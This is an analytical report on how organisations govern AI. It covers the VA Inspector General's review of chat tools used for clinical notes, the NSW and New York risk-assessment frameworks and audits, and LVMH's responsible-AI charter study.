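Two small central teams coordinated AI for health care. The National AI Institute, with three staff, belonged to VHA, while the Chief AI Officer's team belonged to the department-wide IT office. The heads of the two teams collaborated informally, according to VA OIG's preliminary memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), adds that VHA's program offices and field staff could develop or buy AI themselves. They could consult either team but did not need formal approval from either.

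The chat tools did face other checks. Every AI system needed an "authority to operate", VA's security clearance for IT products, before it could handle veterans' data. Charles Worthington, then the Chief AI Officer, also told Congress that VA carried out a thorough agency-level review of each AI "use case", in a September 2025 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). However, VA could only review use cases that someone had already identified.

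VA wanted to combine local experiments with central purchasing. Worthington said he did not want every medical centre to buy its own version of the same product. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Building the Future* (2025) set "federated governance" as a goal. Its strategy let local sites use approved tools when head office had nothing similar, provided they registered their pilots centrally and reported the results. It had no equivalent step for a clinician who found a new use for a tool that VA had already given to everyone.

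### The federal rule and its "high-impact" category

The rule in force, known as M-25-21, was the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. In it, Vought (2025) told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI while keeping safeguards for uses that could do serious harm. This "high-impact" category, in effect a risk tier, covers uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their health.

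An agency must apply seven safeguards to AI classified as high-impact. It must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also let affected people appeal and invite feedback from users and the public. For the impact assessment, someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must look for problems, and a named official must sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but they should still follow the safeguards where feasible.

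Each agency classifies its own uses. Its Chief AI Officer sets up the process, keeps a central record and can reopen any decision that a use is not high-impact. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who believes that a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer. Vought wanted agencies to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" accept risks, so the rule sets up a form of federated review.

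The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The memorandum acknowledges that an AI tool can contribute to a medical decision without being a principal basis for it. But human oversight alone, such as a doctor checking the output, does not take a use out of the category.

VA classed most of the uses in its 2025 AI inventory as high-impact (215 of 367), according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. Agencies had already differed widely in how often they applied the equivalent label under an earlier federal rule with similar categories. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) notes that the Department of Health and Human Services gave it to only four of its 271 uses.

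### The Inspector General's review

The OIG began its review on 14 October 2025, and a government shutdown interrupted the work from 20 October to 12 November. It published the preliminary memorandum on 15 January 2026 because it had found a potential risk to patients. The team finished its interviews on 2 February and its analysis on 5 February, and the OIG published the full report on 11 June. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, interviewed leaders in VHA and the IT office, and searched VA's safety reports. Their published methods do not include testing the chat tools or auditing patients' records.

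The review covered Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which VA built. VA offered both for work with patient information. A user enters clinical information and a prompt, such as "summarise this admission", and can copy the output into the patient's record. VA classed neither tool as high-impact, but it gave that label to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note.

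| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The conversation during a visit | Clinical information and a prompt from the user |
| Common clinical output | A draft note | A draft note or a summary |
| Availability during the review | Pilot | All staff |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing and monitoring as high-impact AI | Yes | No |

VA had no way to measure how often staff used the chat tools for clinical work. By October 2025 more than 100,000 employees had access to VA GPT through its pilot, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs, but that figure includes people who never treat patients. The VA OIG also counted activity on two internal discussion sites over 90 days. The Chief AI Officer's site had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies, and the National AI Institute's had 4,835 users and 585 posts and replies.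 These figures indicate interest in the tools but do not measure how many people used them to write about patients.

The best evidence of clinical use came from an app that two VHA employees had built for sharing prompts. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 of them (59%) as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to upload, so the clinical share of all use could be much higher or lower. The Chief AI Officer's discussion site hosted the app, which shows that clinical use was happening openly.

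The wording of a prompt can change the errors a model makes. The VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. (A hallucination is false content that the AI presents as fact.) The researchers judged 44% of the hallucinations major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. These rates may not apply to VA's tools, but VA had no rates of its own because it had not tested its staff's prompts.

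### Why nobody could count the errors

The inspectors identified a risk to patients but did not count injuries, and VA's records would have made a count very difficult. VA had no label for notes written with AI, so an investigator could not pull a sample and check it for mistakes. VHA's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year but had no category for AI, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in the reports they searched. An employee who reported a wrong drug dose would file the report under medication and might never learn that a chat tool had introduced the error.

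The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that the tools were safe. It is equally weak evidence that they were harming people.

The two AI teams did not involve VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use, although the centre could have helped design a way to track such errors. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors about a single meeting on AI with the VHA office that houses the National AI Institute. Other attempts to make contact had not led to a joint working group. In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision had followed.

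### The search-engine comparison

VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools resembled search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The VA OIG called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool produces new text, such as a note based on the transcript of a visit. A doctor who accepts a drafted note has to notice any errors or omissions in it, rather than writing the note personally as they would after searching for a drug interaction.

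User responsibility is a stronger argument, but it cannot explain why VA put Ambient AI Scribe and the chat tools in different risk tiers, because clinicians are just as responsible for a note that the scribe drafts. They already answer for the notes they sign, and after the January memorandum a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care.

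VA's leaders had a more practical defence. They put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This was close to Vought's wording. It would make little sense to require an impact assessment whenever someone summarised a meeting. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They reported that this was not a high-impact use because they did not rely on AI as the principal basis for their decisions.

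That example suggests that no single risk classification suits a general-purpose tool. The same version of Copilot Chat can be low-risk in an audit office and high-risk on a ward, so an agency has to classify each use separately. VA also took delegation further than Vought's memorandum, which allows trained officials to accept a risk after an assessment. VA left individual clinicians to manage a risk that nobody had assessed.

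### Where the process failed

A central team released the tools, and staff then developed the clinical uses. Security reviewers could check whether VA GPT protected patients' data, but their clearance did not show whether it could summarise a hospital stay accurately. A clinician who wrote a prompt for discharge notes was, in effect, setting up a new clinical product. The prompt did not trigger a purchasing or security check because the clinician did not buy or install anything, and VA did not require a local committee to review it.

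The central teams knew that staff were using chat tools for clinical work. They gave presentations on generative AI in health care, hosted collections of prompts that they had not checked, and shared instructions for using VA GPT for clinical documentation. VHA's guidance on the appropriate use of VA GPT in clinical settings was still a draft. More information would not have fixed the problem unless somebody also had a duty to act on it.

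According to Military Times, VA's AI inventory listed Copilot Chat among commercial products that more than 50,000 staff used for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising reports. That description does not distinguish between a budget memo and a patient's medical history. The inventory also had a category for uses that an agency had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. VA put nothing in that category, so its inventory contained no such decision for clinical notes written with a chat tool.

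The federal rule has a related weakness. Vought counts a major change in an AI tool's purpose or context as a "significant modification", and agencies must describe in the impact assessment how they will reassess the AI after one. But only high-impact uses need an impact assessment. If an agency first classifies a chat tool as an office aid, this procedure doesn't require the agency to reassess the tool when doctors start using it for patient notes. The Chief AI Officer can choose to reopen the classification.

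A wrong classification can also keep local reviewers from examining a use. VA planned to set up AI governance bodies in VHA's regional networks to manage high-impact health care uses. Because the chat tools were not classified as high-impact, these bodies might have had no reason to review them. In a federated system, central and local reviewers can both miss a use if they rely on the same risk classification.

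VA could have reviewed some of the clinical use without slowing down everyone else. Testing each of the 79 clinical prompts on 20 past cases, with a clinician spending 15 minutes on each draft, would have taken 395 hours, or about ten weeks for one full-time person. A department of VA's size could have managed that easily, though it would be a lot of work for a three-person institute. Central testers could have published the prompts that passed, and hospitals could have checked them against their own notes. This would not have covered prompts that staff did not share, which is a reason to combine testing with a label for AI-written notes.

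The inspectors did not conclude that VA had broken the federal rule. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the safeguards for high-impact uses, and the inspectors finished collecting evidence in February.

### VA's response and later changes

VA acted on some of the concerns before the full report came out. After the January memorandum, VA gave the National Center for Patient Safety a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI for VHA. The centre also planned to add an AI category to the reporting system in its next update and to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events. The category should help, but only when the person reporting the event knows that AI played a part.

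The full report made three recommendations to the head of VHA, the Under Secretary for Health:

- review current use of the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and decide who oversees them
- evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should apply to the chat tools
- add AI risks to existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them

John Bartrum, then the Under Secretary, replied in May 2026. He agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the inspectors' first warning. A working group led by the two central AI teams would write the guidance with help from regional AI leaders. For specified clinical uses, the guidance would require performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training.

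These requirements closely resemble the high-impact safeguards, although Bartrum did not commit VA to reclassifying the tools. The guidance would also include penalties for inappropriate use. These could discourage careless use, but also discourage staff from admitting that a chat tool had contributed to an error, especially while VA has no other way to find out.

The people responsible for the tools and the response have since changed. Worthington announced his departure in March 2026, according to MeriTalk, and Kime (2026) reported Bartrum's exit in July in *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*. Neither chat tool could search the web during the review, but VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can. Web search could give clinicians more current information, but its addition means any test of the earlier version would need repeating.

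Meanwhile, VA is expanding its medical AI scribe, the product that it did put through the high-impact process. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that the department wanted an organisation-wide contract before the end of the year.

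## Two state governments: New South Wales and New York

VA's central teams could review only the AI uses that somebody had identified, and state governments face the same difficulty across dozens of separate agencies. In the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW), agencies assess their own AI and send the riskier cases to a central committee for advice. In New York, agencies have worked largely alone under a short central policy. Public auditors have compared the written rules in both states with what agencies did.

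### A seatbelt camera under the 2022 rules

In July 2024 Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, began using AI to detect people not wearing seatbelts properly. Roadside cameras already photographed drivers to catch phone use, and a private company's software now also estimates whether a picture shows a seatbelt offence. The project was among the first to go to the state's AI Review Committee, according to the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), which presents it as an example of good design.

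The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022) sets out the original steps for AI projects. Four senior officers were responsible for the use of the AI's output, the project's results, the system's technical performance and the data. Nobody could hold two of these roles. The officers answered questions about community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency and accountability, then rated the risks and listed measures to reduce them. They could continue the project, continue with more safeguards, or stop. If they couldn't answer a question, they had to treat it as a mid-range risk and begin with a pilot.

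Ratings ran from very low to very high and depended mainly on how the agency used the AI. Software that reviewed people's eligibility for benefits without human input was rated very high risk. A red-light camera whose findings a person acted on was rated mid-range, and a seatbelt camera with human reviewers seems similar.

Transport for NSW requires at least three people to check each possible offence, and officers at Revenue NSW make the final decision on a penalty. Drivers can ask for a review or go to court. The agency deletes images that show no offence, and it developed its privacy controls with the state's Privacy Commissioner. Parliament amended the law in 2023, before the programme started. A research centre at Monash University estimated that the cameras would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years.

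The human checks matter because the programme can scan more than 100 million trips. If the software wrongly flagged one trip in a thousand, reviewers would have 100,000 pictures of innocent people to reject. The auditors don't give the false-alarm rate. They also don't report what the committee recommended, so readers can't tell which safeguards Transport for NSW would have adopted without it.

### How the referral threshold moved

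Under the 2022 rules, a project had to go to the committee if it cost more than A$5 million or drew on the Digital Restart Fund, a state fund for technology projects. Any other project had to go if its residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) was mid-range or higher. In answers to the NSW Parliament in 2024, officials confirmed the mid-range rule and said agencies were responsible for applying the framework to projects below A$5 million.

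A revision in July 2024 raised the risk threshold at which agencies had to consult the committee. According to *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025), an agency now had to do so only if the residual risk was high or very high. For a mid-range risk, it had to run a pilot and obtain an independent risk audit, but only had to consider consulting the committee. The state has since redesigned the framework again. *AI Review Committee*, from Digital NSW, the agency that runs the state's digital policy, gives the current threshold as high or critical risk.

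| Version | How the agency gets a risk rating | Risk level that requires referral |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Its officers judge the risk left after safeguards | Mid-range or higher, plus projects above A$5 million or paid for by the Digital Restart Fund |
| July 2024 | Its officers judge the risk left after safeguards | High or very high |
| Redesign, in use by February 2026 | It answers 16 questions, and a formula rates the risk before mitigations | High or critical |

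The last two thresholds sound alike but treat safeguards differently. Under the 2024 version, officers could list several safeguards for a high-risk tool, conclude that the remaining risk was low, and never have to show the committee that the safeguards worked. The redesign prevents this because the agency cannot use promised safeguards to lower the initial rating.

The 2022 guidance gave a public-facing chatbot as an example of mid-range risk. If the risk stayed at that level after safeguards, the 2022 rules required the agency to go to the committee, while the 2024 rules required only a pilot and an audit. Under the redesign, a chatbot that helps people apply for government services is high-risk, so the agency has to go to the committee, as in 2022.

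Abigail Boyd, a member of parliament, had already been worried about self-rating. She said police officials had told her they had not tested a facial recognition technology for bias, and she asked whether the police had simply assessed it themselves as not risky. Officials from the Department of Customer Service, who were giving evidence about the framework, suggested that she ask the police.

### The committee and its first dozen cases

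The committee has 12 members. Its chair, Ed Santow, is a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and most of the others come from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. Two are serving officials: the state's chief information and digital officer and an assistant police commissioner.

The committee can't stop a project, because agencies make the final decision and remain accountable for it. Under the 2022 rules, an agency that declined a recommendation had to record its reasons, and the guidance warned that the public might be able to obtain those records under the state's information access law. This gave agencies some reason to take the advice seriously. Someone could also use the records to count how often agencies declined recommendations, but neither the Audit Office nor Digital NSW gives a figure.

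Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed a dozen high-value or high-risk projects in its first year, and that all of them needed changes "to pass". They included health and emergency services projects and a face-matching system to speed up background checks on people who work with children. The phrase "to pass" suggests that in practice the committee's advice worked rather like an approval.

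This is the closest NSW has come to publishing a measure of what self-assessment misses. In all 12 cases, people from outside the agency found something to change. If those cases were a fair sample of referred projects, the true share needing changes would probably be above 78%.

But a change could be anything from a clearer privacy notice to a redesigned system, and a committee that always asked for something would have the same record. The figure also excludes projects that agencies rated too low to refer, which are more worrying. The committee could check those by reviewing a random sample each year.

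### From 40 hours to 16 questions

In an interview that Digital NSW published on 13 February 2026, Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI said that an assessment under the first framework took upwards of 40 hours and, even for a low-risk tool, needed a lot of input from specialists. Agencies now begin with 16 questions on matters such as the tool's autonomy, the data it uses and the decisions it influences. A formula then gives the risk level, and agencies use a longer set of questions only for higher-risk cases.

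Ward said the first part takes 15 minutes, while the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a figure of less than 30. Either would save a lot of time. A hundred simple tools would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 4,000 hours at 40 hours each, which is more than two years' work for one person.

These figures come from the designers and cover only the time taken to fill in the form, not to reach a decision. A public chatbot would still need a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, accessibility checks and advice from the committee. The state has given no comparable figure for how long these steps take.

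The scoring combines several methods. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* describes how Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national research agency, helped refine and test the scoring. Some uses are high-risk by default, including those that inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights. The designers also listed 32 critical uses in advance, such as health diagnosis. Other rules flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that gives people no way to challenge the result. A further layer checks for high risks those rules may have missed. The last layer adds up a score and compares it with the earlier results, so a mismatch can reveal an unusual case.

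A simple total would not be enough to identify high-risk tools. In a hypothetical example, an agency scores each tool from 0 to 3 on sensitive data, lack of redress and autonomy, and treats a total of 6 or more as high risk. A tool that scores 3, 2 and 0 totals 5, so it is not rated high risk, although it handles very sensitive data and offers people little redress. A tool with a moderate score of 2 on all three is rated high risk. A rule that flagged any tool combining sensitive data with poor redress would include the first tool whatever its total.

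### What a scored form gains and what it can miss

Scoring should make ratings more consistent, which one study suggests was needed. Bello y Villarino and colleagues applied the 2024 framework's entry test to 163 automated systems in NSW agencies, using short descriptions to judge whether each posed a "potential elevated risk", the condition for a full self-assessment. A second evaluator independently rated a random sample of 34 as "yes", "no" or "could not tell". The two evaluators agreed on 18 (53%), compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

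In 12 of the 16 disagreements, one of the evaluators couldn't tell, and agency staff with full information would probably have resolved many of these. Three of the four direct contradictions were about chatbots. One evaluator thought their autonomy made them risky, and the other thought their narrow subjects kept the risk low. The redesign settles some of these disputes because the same answers always produce the same rating, but two officials can still give different answers about how autonomous a chatbot is.

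Data61 tested the scoring on more than 2,400 AI uses. These included 20 reference cases with known risk levels, drawn from real NSW projects, examples in the European Union's AI Act and databases of AI incidents. CSIRO reports that the scoring consistently identified high-risk cases, but it gives no error rate. Even a perfect result on 20 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The test checked only the formula, so it doesn't show whether officials in two departments would describe the same tool in the same way.

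Officials may also learn which answers trigger review by the committee. The state released the assessment as an Excel spreadsheet, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, so a user could change an answer and see whether the rating fell. The redesign still seems harder to manipulate than the old form, because an auditor can more easily prove that someone gave a false answer about the use of health records than that someone was too optimistic about residual risk.

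The definition of AI leaves a larger gap. Of the systems that Bello y Villarino and colleagues considered risky under the NSW framework, three-fifths did not meet the European Union's definition of AI. They used that definition because the state's own was too open-ended to apply to brief descriptions. NSW also told staff to use the framework when in doubt, so agencies may have assessed some of these systems anyway. Simple automation can do great harm, as it did in Robodebt, the Australian government's discredited scheme for recovering welfare debts. But according to Gliddon's *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (2026), the new state policy excludes processes that follow fixed rules. An agency could therefore scrutinise a chatbot more closely than a faulty formula that issues debt notices.

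There is also a gap in when agencies must reassess their systems. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* explains that agencies must repeat the assessment when a system's features, data, purpose or decision context changes. iTnews understood that they would not have to reassess existing systems that had changed little since their last evaluation. However, a model can become less accurate without anybody changing it, which is why the Massachusetts hospitals checked their sepsis model for drift. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that Revenue NSW had not revisited its risk assessments for the systems behind garnishee orders (which take money from a debtor's wages or bank account) since 2023. State auditors told it to keep a current assessment for every AI and automation tool and to document each tool's expected accuracy.

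### 357 tools and a dozen known reviews

New South Wales's auditors counted AI tools in *Internal controls and governance 2025: Procurement and technology*, a report dated 29 October 2025 (Audit Office of NSW, *State agencies 2025*, 2025). They found 357 tools, some still in pilots, at 21 of the 26 large agencies they examined, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. Of those 21 agencies, 15 said they kept a central inventory, and fewer than half had a formal AI policy. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* adds that only a quarter of agencies had a strategy for getting the most out of AI.

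The dozen committee reviews equal about 3% of the 357 tools, but this is not a referral rate. The reviews date from the committee's first year, whereas the tools were in use or on trial in 2025, and many of them may have been low-risk office software. Calculating a referral rate would require the number of high-risk tools and the number referred over the same period. Digital NSW's page on the committee lists its members and referral rules but no case totals.

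Earlier evidence also suggests that outside review was uncommon. In 2024, the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, published a list of more than 275 automated tools. The Ombudsman's report found "little evidence of any external or independent assessment" (quoted in iTnews, *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*). Agencies did report internal work such as cyber testing, legal advice and privacy assessments. The list included tools that don't use AI, which the committee had no duty to review.

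The 2026 audit looked more closely at ten agencies with heavy or promising uses of AI. All ten had an AI register, but four listed only the uses they had assessed under the state framework. A register like that can't show when an agency has skipped an assessment, because unassessed tools aren't listed.

The auditors then examined 15 projects, five of them above A$5 million. Agencies had applied the framework to 13. The other two systems were in use before the framework existed, but the auditors said agencies should now assess such systems too. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment. The result for the framework is fairly good, but it may overstate how often agencies apply it, since auditors can't easily select a project that nobody has recorded.

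| Among the ten agencies in the 2026 audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned accountability for AI | 10 |
| Considered AI in staff training | 8 |
| Reported regularly to senior managers | 7 |
| Had their own AI policy | 5 |
| Reviewed their risk management for AI | 5 |
| Considered AI in IT policies and testing | 4 |
| Considered AI in procurement rules | 1 |

All ten agencies had decided who was responsible for AI, but only half had adapted their risk management to it. The agencies told the auditors that rules and technology were changing quickly, that staff lacked skills, and that old IT systems made AI hard to integrate. They also complained of unclear decision-making structures and a lack of coordination, which is an argument for more central help.

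The auditors gave agencies until 30 June 2027 to assess every AI system that needs it. The state's AI office replied that its new operational policy, issued in July 2026, would ease some of the problems. According to Gliddon, agencies must now register every AI use on a shared platform, and registration determines whether a use needs an assessment. If agencies comply, the state can compare high-risk uses directly with committee cases. The committee may also become much busier. If one in ten of the 357 tools were high-risk, the committee would have about 36 cases, three times its first-year total.

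### The federal version

On 22 June 2026 the Australian government announced a similar committee for its own agencies. The committee gives non-binding advice on new AI uses that remain high-risk after safeguards, and on any that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), whose chief executive chairs the committee, stressed that agencies remain responsible for managing their own risks.

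All six members, including the Privacy Commissioner and the head of the AI Safety Institute, come from within the federal government. They should know how departments work, but they are less independent than the mostly external committee in NSW. The federal threshold also relies on residual risk, which NSW has just stopped using for referrals.

The federal design goes further in one respect, because its committee will advise on serious AI incidents after an agency has completed its own response. If the committee also looks at the original assessment of each failed system, it could learn which risks reviewers tend to miss. The Digital Transformation Agency promised to publish the committee's terms of reference after a first meeting in late June, along with communiqués from future meetings. These will be more useful if they record the number of cases and whether agencies took the advice.

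### New York: four agencies and an eight-page policy

New York State's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) sets AI policy for state agencies. The state Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited that policy and its use at four agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. He published the results on 3 April 2025 (Bay News 9, *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI*, 2025).

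The eight-page central policy had two sentences on managing bias and referred agencies to federal documents for more detail. ITS had no inventory of the AI in use. The four agencies had no procedures of their own for authorising AI or ensuring its data were reliable, and no formal requirements for human oversight. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes two of the more serious cases. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls under a contract that did not address bias, although a biased system could lead to unfair investigations. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, even though ITS had determined that the policy applied.

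The facial recognition case shows that a central ruling can achieve little without a way to enforce it. ITS reached a view, but the department ignored it and the software remained in use. An NSW agency can also decline the committee's advice, but the 2022 rules at least required it to record its reasons.

The state fairly objected to the audit's timing. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, and by the time it appeared, ITS had updated its policy and hired its first chief AI officer, Shreya Amin. A spokesman said she was already building a stronger governance framework and providing training.

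### An inventory with 19 tools

New York's agencies began reporting their AI to ITS in March 2025, and the state published its first inventory on 30 December. The inventory listed 19 tools from 13 of roughly 100 agencies, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The tools ranged from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. That is about one and a half tools per reporting agency, compared with 17 in the NSW audit. The counts aren't equivalent, because New York asked only for AI that directly affects the public and let agencies withhold some tools for privacy or safety reasons.

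Even so, Zou found gaps in the inventory. The motor vehicles department reported two tools but not the facial recognition system it had used since 2010, which it had also exempted from oversight. The State Police did not appear, although contract records show that it uses Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. Another agency did report using Dataminr. At least seven county social services departments had chatbots that were not in the inventory.

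Officials explained some of the omissions. The State Police said that it follows the state's AI policy and uses Dataminr only for notifications, not criminal investigations. The Division of Criminal Justice Services said ITS had determined that none of the division's products met the state's definition of AI. Onondaga County, which runs one of the chatbots, said it had told a state agency about it and planned to take part in the next round. The director of ITS, Dru Rai, acknowledged that 19 seemed low and guessed that agencies had withheld some tools.

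Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, blamed unclear rules. Staff could reasonably disagree about whether software that ranks grant applications affects the public. She preferred the federal system, in which agencies must decide whether each use is "high-impact". Federal agencies can get this wrong too, as VA did with its chat tools. ITS said it had since given state agencies more documentation and training.

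ITS changed its policy again in June 2026. Some agencies, including the Labor Department, used to have to carry out risk assessments jointly with ITS, but agencies now do them largely on their own. Rai had described this division of labour at a budget hearing in February: "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk."

He was answering a question about Eightfold, a hiring platform that the Labor Department uses to match people with jobs. Eightfold faces a lawsuit alleging illegal screening. The department said it had completed a risk assessment and that the platform added to its existing job-matching work. Local responsibility makes sense because the Labor Department knows its jobseekers better than ITS does. But other agencies considering the same supplier would benefit from a shared assessment, which is less likely now that the joint step has been removed.

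### New York City after three years

DiNapoli's earlier audit of New York City's use of AI, published in 2023, examined a sample of agencies that included the police and the departments of education and buildings, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". His follow-up, published on 27 August 2026, found that the city had partially implemented each of his three recommendations.

The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative tools, set up a steering committee and started a process for assessing risk. According to Smart Cities Dive, it still lacked requirements for approving AI tools, procedures to ensure good data, monitoring for accuracy and bias, and a definition of acceptable use. Without approval requirements, a department has no clear point at which it must stop and seek approval.

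Much of the city's process was also voluntary. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), agencies could treat risk assessments as optional consultations, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. This is progress, but the record number could reflect better reporting, more tools or both.

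City law now requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said work was under way and that the budget included six positions, but it had made no further announcements by the time of the follow-up.

### What an audit of process can show about harm

All these audits mainly checked whether agencies had policies, inventories and assessments, and whether they followed them. *New York Needs Better Oversight of Government AI Systems* (Randall, 2025) reposts an opinion article in which DiNapoli argued that audits help verify that agencies uphold written principles in practice. His state audit did this when it found that the motor vehicles department had exempted itself, but it did not establish how many drivers, if any, the software had wrongly accused of fraud.

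The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates AI incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. In *NY State Audit Warns of AI Oversight Risks in Agencies* (2025), the monitor classed the New York findings as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. That label is reasonable, but, as at VA, the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

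Measuring harm would take a different kind of audit. For the facial recognition system, auditors could take past licence applications that were known to be honest and count how many the software flagged as possible fraud. If it flagged 1% of honest applicants in one racial group and 2% in another, they would need about 2,300 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to find out what happened to the drivers who were wrongly flagged, since a clerk might clear a driver in minutes or suspend the licence for weeks.

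Thorough documentation doesn't prove that a tool is safe. Several tools that New York's agencies did disclose have been the subject of legal disputes. The Labor Department had assessed Eightfold, and another agency had listed distracted-driving detection software that was at the centre of a $4.25 million privacy settlement in 2025. Auditors can use an inventory to decide where to look, but they still have to test the tools.

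NSW may get closer to such a test. Its Audit Office plans a performance audit of how agencies use AI, as part of its 2026 to 2029 work programme. Performance audits assess whether government activities are effective and efficient as well as lawful.

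## Two companies: LVMH and Microsoft

In New South Wales and New York, public auditors could compare what agencies said about their AI with what they did. Companies rarely face that kind of check. The evidence on LVMH comes from a study that its staff helped write, and most of the evidence on Microsoft comes from its annual reports. Both companies leave much of the work to their business units, but Microsoft also has a central office that can impose requirements on a project.

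### One charter and more than 50 units at LVMH

LVMH has more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. Each runs its own data systems, develops its own AI and decides what to deploy. In 2024 the group began working with Stanford researchers to assess how the units put the group's AI principles into practice. The work was planned to run from June 2024 to May 2025.

The group had already issued a charter on responsible AI, with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. It applied to every unit, and each had to work out how to comply. But the central compliance checks were unfinished, as Jafari Meimandi and colleagues note, so head office could not be sure which units had complied. Still, the units had some central support, as group-level teams had helped develop more than half of the AI systems in use.

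LVMH staff chose which systems to assess, giving priority to those that units used often or that carried high risk, such as tools for recommending products, forecasting sales and choosing marketing audiences. At first, the researchers sent out questions and then held interviews. Midway through, they began asking for written answers first and used the interviews to clarify them, which let them include people from more regions and departments. They spoke to central legal and governance staff as well as to data scientists and project leads in the units. They checked the answers against internal documents and used a standard "model card" to record each system's purpose, data, tests and limits.

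The researchers did not examine code or system data, or measure accuracy or fairness themselves. If a data scientist told them that a model treated all groups of customers alike, they could ask for supporting documents but could not test the model. They presented the project as a learning exercise because they thought an audit would make people defensive. This probably made the answers franker, but no easier to verify.

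The study also excluded AI that LVMH had bought from other companies. Epic's sepsis model and New York's hiring platform were both outside products, so the study leaves out much of what deployment reviewers usually handle.

### How the units differed

The researchers found four patterns, though they do not name any unit or give the number of interviews. The most basic was that units treated the charter as advice, interpreting it according to their own priorities, experience with AI and view of the risks. The charter's influence also depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit championed it.

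Teams also had trouble turning principles into tests. Some units measured fairness when evaluating models, while others measured only performance. Suppose a tool chooses which customers to invite to a product launch, and it invites 10% of those under 40 but only 4% of those over 60. A unit that checks only sales per invitation might approve the tool, while a unit that compares age groups would have to explain the gap. The group had supplied software for measuring fairness and explaining models, but teams were often unsure which measures mattered for a particular system.

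Practice also varied between regions and business functions. Expectations about consent and disclosure differ between countries, and units did not apply fairness tests uniformly. Teams in marketing, forecasting and customer service often worked with different assumptions and risk thresholds. Some of this variation is sensible, since a sales forecast usually affects customers less directly than a tool that decides which offers they see. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues point out that existing frameworks rarely specify how much variation is acceptable. Without a limit, head office can't easily tell a reasonable local decision from a weak one.

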